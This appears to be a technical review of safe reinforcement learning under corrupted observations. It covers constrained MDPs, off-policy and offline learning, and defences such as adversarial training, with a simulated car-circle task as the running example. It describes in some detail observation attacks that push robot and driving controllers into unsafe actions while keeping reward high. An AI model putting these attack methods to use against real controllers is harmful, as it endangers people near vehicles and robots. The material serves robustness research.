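# Learning safe policies from benign off-policy data when observations may be corrupted

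## The problem: a safety constraint, old data and unreliable observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing the task. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, a second number that counts violations of a safety rule, and seeks the policy that earns the highest reward while keeping the total cost under a limit.

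This is harder in practice because the training data may come from policies other than the one being trained, and the agent's observations may be wrong. *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) addresses both difficulties. It aims to train a policy that stays within its cost limit when its observations are corrupted, using only data from an agent whose observations were not attacked. A related problem is learning from a fixed dataset in which some of the recorded states are wrong. The two problems share most of their vocabulary and their results are easily confused, but they need different methods.

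### A car, a circle and a cost limit

A small simulated task called Car-Circle can illustrate most of the definitions. The version used here comes from *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), an open-source collection of 16 environments for testing reinforcement learning under safety constraints. The agent controls a four-wheeled car by setting a target wheel speed and a steering angle. It earns reward for driving round a circle and incurs cost for leaving a zone between two straight boundaries. The zone is narrower than the circle, so a car that follows the whole circle crosses the boundaries on every lap.

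Let the car be at position (x, y) with velocity (v_x, v_y), at distance d from the centre of a circle of radius R. In the form that Liu and colleagues used, apart from a term specific to each robot, the two signals are:

reward = (x·v_y − y·v_x) / (1 + |d − R|)

cost = 1 if |x| > x_lim, and 0 otherwise

The numerator of the reward is large when the car moves fast around the centre, and the denominator is smallest when the car is exactly on the circle. The cost depends on only one coordinate and is 1 for every step the car spends outside the boundary. Each run of the task, called an episode, lasts 300 steps. The 2023 experiments allowed a total cost of 5 per episode, so the car may spend five steps beyond the boundary, on average.

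Reward and safety conflict strongly here. When Gronauer trained the car with an algorithm that ignores cost, its cost was 5.49 times his limit for the task. The best of the four algorithms that took cost into account stayed within the limit and earned 76 per cent as much reward.

The general form of such a task is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r, a cost function c, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution of starting states. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its discounted return is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

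V_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Replacing the rewards with costs gives V_c(π), the expected discounted cost. The problem is to maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ, where κ is the cost threshold.

This definition of safety is weaker than it may sound. It constrains an average, so a car that spends 50 steps outside in one episode out of ten, and none in the other nine, meets an episode limit of 5. The discounting matters too. To turn a limit for a whole episode into a discounted threshold, Liu and colleagues assume that a violation is equally likely at every step. For an episode of H steps with limit κ_H this gives

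κ = κ_H · (1 − γ^H) / (H(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.995, the value reported for several of the comparison methods, the limit of 5 steps becomes a κ of about 2.6. A car that spends the first 289 steps of every episode inside and the last 11 outside would meet that threshold, even though 11 steps is more than twice the original limit.

Learning algorithms usually estimate V_r and V_c with learned functions called critics. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) estimates the discounted future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The cost critic Q_c(s, a) does the same for cost. A critic learns from single transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the next state, a reward and a cost. For each transition, training moves Q_c(s, a) towards c + γQ_c(s′, a′), which is the cost just incurred plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Here a′ is an action that the current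 policy would take in s′. In Car-Circle, a good cost critic gives a high value to steering towards the boundary several steps before the car reaches it. The transitions can come from any policy, so old data can be used for training.

### Where the data comes from

The behaviour policy is the policy that chose the actions in the data. An on-policy method learns only from fresh data collected with the current policy. The policy drives the car for a while, is updated, and then drives again. This takes a lot of experience. For the car, Gronauer collected batches of 32,000 steps and trained for 100 to 1,500 epochs, depending on the task.

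Off-policy methods also learn from data that other policies produced, including earlier versions of the policy in training. They store past transitions in a growing replay buffer and sample from it for each update. In offline learning, the learner cannot interact with the environment and has only a log, a fixed dataset of recorded transitions. In the benchmark suite from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the learner also does not know which policies produced the log. The log for Car-Circle contains 1,450 trajectories of 300 steps each, according to *GAS* (2026), a paper on balancing reward and cost in offline learning.

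Off-policy learning differs from offline learning because the learner can gather new data that may correct its errors. Suppose the cost critic wrongly rates a manoeuvre near the safety boundary as harmless. An off-policy learner that still drives will eventually try the manoeuvre, cross the boundary and record the cost. An offline learner has only the log, so the error will remain if the log contains nothing like that manoeuvre.

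SAFER, the 2023 method for benign data by Liu and colleagues, is off-policy but not offline. In every training iteration, the car drives under its current policy with unaltered observations, and the algorithm adds the new transitions to the replay buffer before sampling from it. The experiments therefore do not test whether the same training would work from a fixed log recorded by someone else.

### When the agent sees the wrong state

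The definitions so far let the policy act on the true state, but a real agent acts on an observation of it, which may contain errors. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) modelled the error as a function ν that maps the true state s to another state ν(s), which the policy receives instead. The distance between ν(s) and s can be at most ε. For Car-Circle, they used an ε of 0.05 and measured distance by the largest change in any component, so every number in the observation can shift by up to 0.05.

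The perturbation changes only the policy's input. The policy draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the car moves from its true state s according to the transition rule P(s′ | s, a). Reward and cost follow from this true movement. Suppose the car is just inside the boundary, but its observation places it 0.05 further in. A policy that would have turned if it had observed the true position goes straight instead. The car crosses the boundary and incurs a cost of 1, even though its observation may still show it inside.

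This way of modelling the error is now common. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) uses it in a "state-adversarial" decision process for ordinary reinforcement learning, without a cost. *TCRL* (2026) applies the same ε-bounded change to constrained problems and specifies that it occurs at every time step during testing.

According to the 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, such errors can come from sensor noise or from mistakes in the perception system that supplies the policy's observations, for example in software that estimates positions from camera images. These errors are unintentional and many are harmless, but an attacker deliberately chooses harmful ones. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent, which learns to choose bounded perturbations that lead a driving agent into unsafe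 actions over several steps.

Researchers study the attacker even where noise is the real worry, because a policy that keeps its expected cost under κ against the most harmful perturbation within ε also does so against every other perturbation within ε. This includes random perturbations, since Liu and colleagues proved in 2022 that no random perturbation can raise the expected cost above what the best deterministic attacker achieves. The guarantee doesn't cover perturbations larger than ε, such as when a position sensor fails outright and reports the far side of the circle.

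### What "benign" means, and what it leaves open

One way to prepare a policy for wrong observations is to train it on them. The 2022 paper used adversarial training, in which an attacker altered each observation while the car gathered data, and the algorithm learned from the resulting trajectories. This takes computing time in a simulator, but on a road it would mean repeatedly making a moving vehicle misjudge its position before it has learned to cope. Liu and colleagues listed the need to attack the agent during data collection as a limitation of their method, because it could be expensive in real applications.

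Liu and colleagues start from this difficulty in their 2023 paper. They argue that corrupting a self-driving vehicle's vision system to collect training data could cause catastrophic accidents, whereas benign datasets are much easier to obtain. They give no figures for the second claim, and they ran all their experiments in simulation. The claim is still plausible, since any vehicle with a recorder produces benign data in ordinary use.

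They define benign data as "the natural training samples without attacks", in contrast to "corrupted data", which consists of trajectories from an agent under attack. "Benign" therefore describes how the data was collected. It does not guarantee that the records are accurate or that the behaviour in them is safe.

The logs of the offline benchmark show that data can be unsafe even when nobody attacked the agents that produced it. *GAS* reports a total cost of up to 100 for a single Car-Circle trajectory. In the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues, a policy that copied the actions in the whole Car-Circle log had a cost of 3.74 times the threshold, averaged over three thresholds. The figure fell to 0.84 times when the policy copied only the trajectories that met the constraint. Liu and colleagues included both safe and unsafe trajectories intentionally, to cover many combinations of reward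 and cost, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still uses the suite for that mix of safe and unsafe driving.

Accuracy is a separate matter. Even without an attacker, a position sensor can drift, or a recorder can pair an action with the state from a moment earlier. The benchmark suite includes a filter that imitates one kind of bad record by relabeling the total cost of some high-cost trajectories as low and raising their total reward, without changing the states. Below, a "corrupted log" means one in which some recorded states differ from the true ones. The 2023 paper instead uses "corrupted data" for errors in what the agent saw while it was driving.

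A log can be free of attack, accurate or low in violations without having the other two properties. A reckless driver in a car with a drifting sensor produces data that is free of attack but inaccurate and full of violations. If an experimenter attacks a simulated car, sees it cross the boundary and saves the true state from the simulator, the log is accurate but contains both an attack and a violation. Adversarial training can produce a log that is low in violations but attacked and inaccurate. Liu and colleagues describe this training as storing the altered states, and the finished policy had an average cost of only 0.28 per Car-Circle episode under an attack designed to maximise cost. A log of that car's driving, stored in the same way, would show very few violations but contain the wrong positions.

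The versions of the problem differ in where the error enters.

| Where the error enters | What happens in Car-Circle | Version of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| During collection | The car sees a shifted position and acts on it while gathering data | Training on rollouts under attack, which the benign-data version is meant to avoid |
| In the stored record | The log gives a position where the car was not | Learning offline from a corrupted log |
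| At deployment | The trained car sees a position up to ε away from its true one | Learning from benign data, then staying under κ when observations are perturbed |

A single miscalibrated position sensor can introduce errors at all three points. It gives the behaviour policy wrong positions, which also enter the log if the recorder saves the sensor's output. If the sensor stays on the car, the new policy will receive wrong positions too. The resulting log is benign by the 2023 definition but corrupted by the one used here. SAFER would not detect the fault, because it treats the states in its replay buffer as correct and generates its training perturbations around them. If a stored position is off by more than ε, the true position lies outside the range of perturbations that the policy trains on.

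## How small observation errors make a safe policy unsafe

In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained a simulated car on Car-Run, a task that rewards driving fast down a corridor and adds cost for crossing the corridor's sides or breaking a speed limit. The trained car averaged a cost of 0.16 per episode, well under the limit of 5. Its cost rose to 184 when an attacker shifted each number in its observations by at most 0.05. An episode lasts 200 steps, so the car went from almost no violations to nearly one per step.

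Small observation errors can make a safe policy unsafe because the best policies for a constrained task tend to lie right at the safety limit, with higher rewards just beyond it.

### Tempting policies

Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that meets the constraint. In Car-Circle, following the whole circle at full speed is tempting. Every tempting policy must violate the constraint, because no policy that meets it can earn more than the best one that does. Ordinary reinforcement learning could in principle solve a task that has no tempting policies, because the policy with the highest reward would already be safe.

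Where tempting policies do exist, the optimal safe policy spends its whole cost allowance, so that V_c(π) = κ. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best safe policy had an expected cost of 3 against a limit of 5, and some tempting policy had a cost of 53. Before each episode, the agent could toss a biased coin and follow the tempting policy with probability 0.04 and the safe one otherwise. The expected cost would be 0.04 × 53 + 0.96 × 3 = 5, which meets the limit. The expected reward would be higher than before, because one episode in 25 now earns more. The supposed best policy was therefore not the best. For a safe policy π* and a tempting policy π′, the probability that uses up the allowance is

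α = (κ − V_c(π*)) / (V_c(π′) − V_c(π*))

This result requires the agent to remember the coin toss for the whole episode, which a policy of the form π(a | s) cannot do. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the lemma for an augmented class of policies with an extra input that stores the outcome. They argue that most tasks don't need this extension, because ordinary policies can usually achieve any cost between that of a safe policy and that of a tempting one. The result, like the constraint, holds only in expectation.

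Trained policies are not exactly optimal, and those in the 2022 experiments stayed below the cost limit of 5. Without an attack, their average cost was 0.16 on Car-Run and 1.32 on Car-Circle. This gap gave little protection, probably because a policy can have a low cost and still be close to violating the constraint. A car that drives just under the speed limit for the whole episode has a cost of zero, but slightly more throttle would put it over the limit at every step. Reward on Car-Run depends mainly on how far the car advances at each step, and it rose by only 11 per cent under the attack that produced a cost of 184, which fits this explanation.

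### Raising the cost or raising the reward

The maximum-cost (MC) attacker looks for the observation that leads the policy to the most costly action. In true state s, it chooses

ν_MC(s) = the s̃ within distance ε of s that maximises E[Q_c(s, ã)], with ã drawn from π(· | s̃)

The policy receives the false state s̃, while the cost critic evaluates the resulting action in the true state s. The maximum-reward (MR) attacker solves the same problem with Q_r in place of Q_c. Both attackers start from the true observation and move it in small steps along the critic's gradient, pulling it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. This takes less than 10 milliseconds per observation. It requires access to the policy's network and its critics, which a developer testing a policy has but an outsider usually lacks.

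An attack that raises the reward of an optimal safe policy makes that policy unsafe, even though training also tries to increase reward. Under the attack, the policy behaves like a tempting policy, and every tempting policy violates the constraint. In Car-Circle, an observation error that makes the car follow the circle more closely also takes it across the boundary. The argument applies only to an optimal safe policy, and only if ε is large enough for the attacker to raise its reward.

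Higher reward can also hide the violations. Liu and colleagues call an attack effective if it increases the expected cost and stealthy if it does not reduce the expected reward. They argue that operators can easily monitor speed or distance to a goal, whereas a safety problem may stay invisible until a collision. In their experiments, the MR attack raised the ordinary policy's reward in four of six tasks but was not stealthy in the other two. The reward fell from 447 to 296 on Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 on the drone version of that task, and an operator would notice drops of that size.

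Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning aimed to reduce reward. They often leave a constrained agent safe because, for example, a car that makes poor progress tends to stay well below the speed limit. On Car-Run, an attack that minimised reward cut it from 561 to 497 and caused no violations. The maximum action difference (MAD) attack instead picks the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. It reduced the Car-Run reward to 501, with a cost of 0.04. Uniform random noise of the same size produced a higher cost of 16.7.

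MAD is sometimes harmful, and it raised the cost on Drone-Run to 48. Its effect depends partly on which states it perturbs. Liu and colleagues built an adaptive version that perturbs the observation only in states with a high estimated future cost. On Car-Circle, where a wrong action matters most when the car is already close to the boundary, this raised the cost under attack from 4.9 to 21.9.

### A bound on the harm from one wrong observation

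Liu and colleagues also derived a limit on how much harm a single false observation can do. Suppose that an attacker changes what the agent sees in state s but leaves every later observation alone. Let Ṽ_c(s) be the expected discounted cost from s with this one error, and V_c(s) the cost without it. Then

Ṽ_c(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2Lε · (p_s·C_m + γC_m / (1 − γ))

- L measures how sharply the policy reacts to its input. If the observation moves by a distance δ, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most Lδ.
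- ε is the largest distance between the observation and the true state.
- p_s is the probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step under the riskiest available action.
- C_m is the largest cost possible in one step.
- γ is the discount factor.

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p_s = 0.1, C_m = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor outside the brackets is 0.1. Inside the brackets, the immediate risk is 0.1 and the horizon term, which covers all later steps, is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. The bound is 0.1 × 99.1, or about 9.9, and the immediate risk contributes only 0.01 to that total.

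The horizon term is this large because the derivation allows for the worst case, in which the agent incurs the maximum cost at every step after its mistake. A competent policy would usually recover. If the expected cost from every state the agent could reach next were at most 3, the same derivation would give 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.99 × 3), or about 0.31.

Reducing p_s to zero lowers the bound only from 9.91 to 9.90. The formula therefore gives little support to the advice Liu and colleagues draw from the p_s term, that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states, although the advice is sensible. Smoothness has a much larger effect, because halving L halves the bound. The bound is useless for a policy that reacts very sharply, because once L exceeds about 10, the bound is higher than 100, the largest discounted cost that any policy can incur with these values.

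A companion theorem covers errors at every step of an episode. With the same values, it allows the cost to exceed κ by about 20,600, although the maximum possible cost is 100. The theory is useful for identifying which quantities matter, but estimating how much harm to expect requires experiments.

### The 2022 experiments

Liu and colleagues used a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" in the Run and Circle tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, giving six combinations of robot and task. They trained each method with five random seeds and tested every policy for 50 episodes under each attack. The perturbation size ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots, in both training and testing.

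All the methods in the main comparison build on PPO-Lagrangian (PPOL), an on-policy algorithm that penalises cost with a weight that rises while the cost is above its limit. They include ordinary PPOL, a version trained with random noise in its observations, and two defences that use an attacker during training.

SA-PPOL, short for state-adversarial PPOL, adapts a defence from ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent gathers data with its true observations. The algorithm then finds a harmful perturbation of each visited state and penalises the policy for acting differently on the perturbed state than on the true one. The original form finds these perturbations with the MAD attack, and Liu and colleagues added variants that use MC and MR.

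The paper's method, ADV-PPOL, applies adversarial training to PPOL, with MC or MR as the attacker during data collection. After each round, the algorithm updates the critics and the attacker. It increases ε gradually, because a strong attack at the start could stop the agent from exploring.

| Training method | Car-Run reward, no attack | Car-Run cost, MC / MR attack | Car-Circle reward, no attack | Car-Circle cost, MC / MR attack |
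|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPOL | 561 | 184.0 / 184.1 | 447 | 38.6 / 89.2 |
| PPOL with random noise | 557 | 183.8 / 183.9 | 430 | 70.9 / 95.2 |
| SA-PPOL | 534 | 13.8 / 11.8 | 436 | 126.3 / 94.2 |
| SA-PPOL (MC) | 552 | 3.3 / 2.7 | 439 | 91.1 / 87.6 |
| ADV-PPOL (MC) | 506 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 270 | 1.4 / 9.0 |
| ADV-PPOL (MR) | 498 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 275 | 2.2 / 1.7 |

Training with random noise made almost no difference on Car-Run. Random shifts seldom point in a harmful direction for many steps in a row, so the policy rarely trains on the errors an attacker would choose. Noise did help the drone on its Run task, where the cost under the MC attack fell from 79 to 0.04, but the cost under the MR attack was still 33.

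ADV-PPOL brought the Car-Run cost down to about zero but reduced the unattacked reward from 561 to 506, a loss of 10 per cent. On Car-Circle, the loss was 40 per cent. That is a lot of reward to lose if the real errors are milder than the attacks used in training.

SA-PPOL kept more of its reward but was much less reliable. Its MR variant barely learned to move on two of the six tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that the MR attacker finds false observations that would lead the policy to take high-reward actions. The penalty then teaches the policy to respond to those observations as it would to the true, less rewarding state, which steers it away from high rewards.

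In Car-Circle, the car trained against MC had a cost of 1.4 under that attack but 9.0 under MR, which is above the limit of 5. The guarantee covers the true worst-case attack, but the attacker used in practice follows the gradient of a learned critic and can miss it. A low cost under MC is therefore evidence that a policy is robust, but it doesn't prove it.

Like PPOL, three other safe learning algorithms exceeded the limit under attack when trained without robust training. FOCOPS, which is on-policy like PPOL, had a cost of 27 on Car-Run under MC, and adversarial training reduced this to 0.45. SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO, which are off-policy, had costs that reached roughly 66 to 113 on Car-Circle under MC.

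The Car-Run settings for ADV-PPOL are 100 epochs with batches of 40,000 steps, which amounts to four million steps, or 20,000 episodes, under attack. A simulator ran these episodes in about four hours, but a physical car would have to drive every one. Learning from benign data is meant to avoid collecting such episodes. SA-PPOL doesn't need them either, but it still needs fresh data from the current policy at every update. In 2022, Liu and colleagues left robust training for off-policy learners to future work, and their 2023 paper reports that ADV-PPOL's adversarial training fails on replayed data.

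### What has held up since

Later work confirms that constrained policies are fragile and shows that an attacker needs less access than the MC and MR methods assume. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack built from 20 recorded episodes of safe driving and practice in a matching simulator. The attacker uses these to learn a stand-in for the target policy, a model of how observations change, and a score that separates the safe driver's states from those of a less careful learner. It then designs perturbations against the stand-in and applies them to the real policy. With ε = 0.10, the attack raised the cost of the ordinary Car-Circle policy that Liu and colleagues had released from 1.1 to 96.8.

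Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Their attack drove it off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random perturbations of the same size did so in none of five. The attack altered the encoded camera image inside the software, so the test represents a compromised perception system rather than physical tampering with the scene.

Their results also support the warning that reward can hide violations, although not in every task. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9 while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. On Drone-Run, stronger attacks raised both reward and cost, but the reward never exceeded 964, compared with 1,137 without an attack. An operator who knew the normal reward could have noticed the drop.

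The 2022 ranking of defences may not hold for larger perturbations. When Fan and colleagues attacked the released policies at ε = 0.10, ADV-PPOL (MC) had a cost of 65 on Car-Circle and 108 on Drone-Run, where the ordinary policy had a cost of 66. SA-PPOL (MC) had costs of 0.8 and 0, respectively. The perturbations were twice as large as those used to train the car and four times as large as those used to train the drone, so this result does not contradict the earlier one, but it suggests that the protection from adversarial training can disappear outside the training range. Fan and colleagues tested only one trained policy per method and task, and the regularised drone policy, SA-PPOL (MC), earned about half the ordinary policy's reward. Adversarial training still helped against random noise of the same size, with costs of at most 15 on Car-Circle compared with 48 for the ordinary policy.

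A wider physical margin also helped. Fan and colleagues used FOCOPS to train Car-Run policies that drove more slowly and earned 7 to 15 per cent less reward than the ordinary PPOL policy. Under attack, these policies had zero cost up to ε = 0.10 and a cost between 29 and 68 at ε = 0.20, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy. The algorithm alone does not explain this, since the FOCOPS policies of 2022 failed at ε = 0.05. The lower speed is the more likely reason, which supports the view that policies are fragile because they operate so close to the limit.

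Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the problem to teams in which an attacker corrupts the observations of only some agents. The other agents may compensate, for example by moving out of the way. The attacker therefore chooses the actions that would cause the most harm even if the rest of the team responds as well as it can, then looks for small observation errors that lead the corrupted agents to take them. This attack produced higher costs than earlier ones while largely preserving the team's reward. Zhu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the added cost that grows linearly with ε and quadratically with the number of corrupted agents. As with the bound for a single agent, the actual harm may be far smaller.

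*TCRL* independently tests adversarial training, with ten seeds on four tasks. Under the MC attack, the ordinary and noise-trained policies averaged costs between 11 and 282. ADV-PPOL (MC) again did well on Car-Run, with a cost of 0.44, and its highest cost across the four tasks was 8.6. It was weaker against errors that build up gradually, as they might in a drifting sensor. An attack of this kind raised its cost to 25 and 29 on two tasks with a ball-shaped robot.

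*TCRL* proposes a method that reduced those two costs to 3.8 and 1.6. The method trains a cost critic on the highest-cost action that the policy could take for any observation within ε of the next state, so the critic needs no explicit attacker. Under the MC attack, however, the method had a higher cost than ADV-PPOL on all four tasks. It also still collects its training trajectories from an agent under attack, so it does not remove the burden that led Liu and colleagues to use benign data.

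## Why safety is harder to learn from old data than online

Adversarial training requires fresh driving under attack, which learning from stored data would avoid. However, a policy's cost is harder to estimate from stored data than from fresh episodes, even if nobody attacked the agent and every record is correct. Much of the difficulty arises because the cost critic has to estimate the cost of actions that the data may not contain.

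### One update of the cost critic

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) describes the update for CVPO, one of the off-policy algorithms that failed under attack in the 2022 experiments. The update starts with a stored transition (s, a, s′, r, c). Suppose the car was near the boundary in state s, the behaviour policy steered inwards, and the car reached s′ without a violation, so c = 0. The algorithm draws a next action a′ from the current policy in state s′ and moves Q_c(s, a) towards the usual target, c + γQ_c(s′, a′). It computes Q_c(s′, a′) with a slowly changing copy of the critic, which keeps the target steady.

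The log records the state s, action a, cost c and next state s′, but not a′, the action the current policy would take in s′, because the behaviour policy did something else there. If the current policy would keep following the circle, the log may contain no car that did so from a similar position. The critic, a neural network, still outputs a value for that action by extrapolating from other states and actions.

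Suppose that holding the circle from s′ has a true discounted cost of 20, but the critic returns 1. The target for Q_c(s, a) is then about 1, when it should be 19.9. Later updates use this value in the targets for earlier states, and each step back shrinks the error only by the factor γ. With γ = 0.995, an error of 19 at s′ is still about 15 at the state fifty steps earlier on the policy's path.

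*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) identified this step as a crucial difficulty in learning from fixed data. The problem persists even when effective experts produced the data. In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues use "extrapolation error" for mistakes that arise when a learned policy goes beyond the data.

### Why the errors lead to violations

An inaccurate critic tends to make a policy too reckless rather than too cautious, because training selects actions using the critic's estimates and so favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

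Suppose ten actions missing from the log offer similar rewards, and each has a true future cost of 4, above the threshold of 2.59. The critic's estimate for each action is independently too high or too low by 2, with equal probability, so it is either 6 or 2. The chance that at least one of the ten estimates is 2 is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. A policy that maximises reward under the threshold will then choose an action with an estimated cost of 2, even though its true cost is 4. The critic's expected error for each action is zero, but its error for the chosen action is almost always −2.

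Errors in the other direction cause the policy to avoid actions that are actually safe. This loses reward but does not cause violations.

In many constrained methods, the error also affects the policy through the penalty weight. Like PPOL, these methods penalise cost with an adjustable weight λ, here by training the policy to maximise Q_r − λQ_c. If the critic underestimates cost, λ falls too, which weakens the penalty just when the policy needs it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, warn that small errors can spread between the two critics and the policy because training updates them together. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that such methods need a fixed threshold, because changing it during training can make λ unstable.

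This preference helps a learner that still drives correct its errors faster, because it steers the car towards the actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe. CVPO collects 20 new trajectories in every iteration, and correcting the critic this way involves real violations. An offline learner has the same preference but never gets data on the results of those actions.

### Whose states the constraint averages over

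A policy's safety constraint applies to the states that the policy itself visits. CVPO's theory defines the constraint over those states, but its algorithm solves the problem on a batch of states from the replay buffer, many of which come from earlier policies.

Averaging the cost over the buffer's states can hide a violation even if the critic is perfect. Suppose that 90 per cent of the buffer's states lie well inside the Car-Circle zone, with a future cost of 0.5, and 10 per cent lie near the boundary, with a future cost of 12. The average is 1.65, below a threshold of 2.59. If the new policy spends 30 per cent of its time near the boundary, the average over its own states is 3.95, above the threshold. Conversely, a buffer full of reckless driving can make a careful policy look unsafe. In online training, new trajectories gradually bring the buffer closer to the current policy, whereas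 an offline log does not change.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, include a related mismatch in their safety bound. The true cost of a policy is an average over starting states, but their training averages over all the states in the log. The bound therefore contains the term

2 · C_max / (1 − γ) · TV

where C_max is the largest cost in one step and TV, the total variation distance, measures the difference between the two sets of states on a scale from 0 to 1. With C_max = 1 and γ = 0.995, a TV of only 0.05 adds 20 to the permitted cost, nearly eight times a threshold of 2.59. Only one logged state in 300 is a starting state in Car-Circle, so the real distance is probably much larger. The bound identifies a source of error, but it gives no useful limit for a log like this one.

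### Rare costs and a converted limit

Costs are also sparse. If a car uses its full allowance of 5 violations per 300-step episode, a batch of 300 transitions, the size used for CVPO, contains five costly transitions on average. If the car averages one violation every two episodes, about 60 per cent of such batches contain none. The reward critic learns from nearly every transition, while the cost critic depends on a few violations and its own estimates of how earlier actions led to them.

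The conversion of the episode limit into a discounted threshold adds another error. The formula given earlier assumes that a violation is equally likely at every step, which for Car-Circle means a probability of 5/300, or 1/60. It multiplies this probability by the sum of the discount weights:

κ = (κ_H / H) · (1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1))

For γ = 0.995, γ³⁰⁰ is about 0.222, so the weights add up to 0.778 / 0.005, or about 155.5. Dividing by 60 gives κ ≈ 2.59. With γ = 0.99, the value used for CVPO, the same limit becomes about 1.58.

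If violations cluster, the converted limit no longer matches the episode limit. Three violations in the first three steps have a discounted cost of 2.99, so the learner rejects a policy that the episode limit would allow. If violations come late, the learner can accept a policy that the episode limit would reject, as in the earlier example of 11 steps at the end of an episode. A car that starts well inside the zone needs time to reach the boundary, so its violations probably come later than the formula assumes, which would make the converted limit too lenient. On-policy methods can avoid this problem by counting violations in complete, fresh episodes.

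### What reusing data saves

Despite these problems, off-policy learning has an important safety advantage. Each transition can contribute to many updates, so the agent needs less interaction and has fewer chances to break the rule during training. A policy that stayed exactly at the Car-Circle limit would commit about 67,000 violations in four million training steps, but only about 6,700 if it needed a tenth as many steps.

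Kuznetsov (2024), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-policy*, tested six off-policy algorithms on 30 environments from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated safety tasks. The algorithms scored better on safety metrics than on-policy algorithms with the same performance. Liu and colleagues report that CVPO was up to 1,000 times more sample-efficient than on-policy methods, counting both interactions and violations. They shortened the episodes and fixed the layout of some tasks to speed up training, so the factor may not hold in other settings. SAFER is also off-policy and should share this advantage.

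Learning from old data reduces safety violations during training. A fully offline learner causes none before deployment, but any error in its cost estimate first shows up when the policy is in use.

### How offline methods limit the error

Current methods intervene at different points in the update. One approach removes the unrecorded action a′ altogether. FISOR, the 2024 method by Zheng and colleagues, estimates the value of the next state using only the actions in the log. It also replaces the sum of future costs with the worst future violation. If h(s) is positive in an unsafe state and zero or negative in a safe one, the target is

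(1 − γ)h(s) + γ · max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

Here V_h(s′) approximates the smallest worst-case violation achievable from s′ using the logged actions. The training loss gives nine times as much weight to action values below the current estimate as to those above it, which moves V_h towards the values of the safest logged actions. If V_h is positive, a violation is unavoidable and the state is called infeasible.

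FISOR imitates logged actions, weighting them differently in feasible and infeasible states. In feasible states, it favours the actions with high reward among those that keep the car safe, and in infeasible states it favours actions that reduce the violation. The policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action in several steps and can represent very different choices in the same state. Each time the policy acts, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and picks the safest. When Zheng and colleagues used an ordinary cost value to identify feasible states, FISOR's reward on Car-Circle fell from 0.40 to 0.01 and its cost rose from 0.11 to 2.16 times the limit.

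*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSPC, a method that learns a compressed description of safe behaviour. It trains an encoder that turns a state and action into a short code, and a decoder that turns the state and code back into an action. Training gives more weight to low-cost actions, so the most probable codes produce actions that the critic rates as safe. A second encoder then chooses codes for high reward within that probable region. The weights in the cost loss pull the state's value towards the lowest-cost logged actions, although Koirala and colleagues describe the loss as a guard against underestimation. That protection seems to come mainly from leaving unrecorded actions out of the critic's targets.

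*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) presents DRCORL, which trains a diffusion model to imitate the behaviour policy and uses it as a regulariser to keep the learned policy close to the logged actions. This limits how far the critic has to extrapolate, but does not by itself make the policy safe if the logged driving was reckless.

Safe-DQL, by Kushwaha and colleagues, also imitates the log with a diffusion policy, but directly raises the cost estimate by training two cost critics and using the larger of their estimates. It penalises actions whose estimate exceeds κ. If the critics' errors were independent and symmetrical, this would cut the chance of an underestimate from one half to one quarter. But both critics learn from the same log and may be wrong in the same places. The safety proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that at least one critic does not underestimate cost by more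 than a small margin.

*LexiSafe* (2026) optimises safety first and reward afterwards so that, unlike in a weighted sum, a high reward cannot compensate for a high estimated cost. An action can still pass the safety stage if the critic underestimates its cost.

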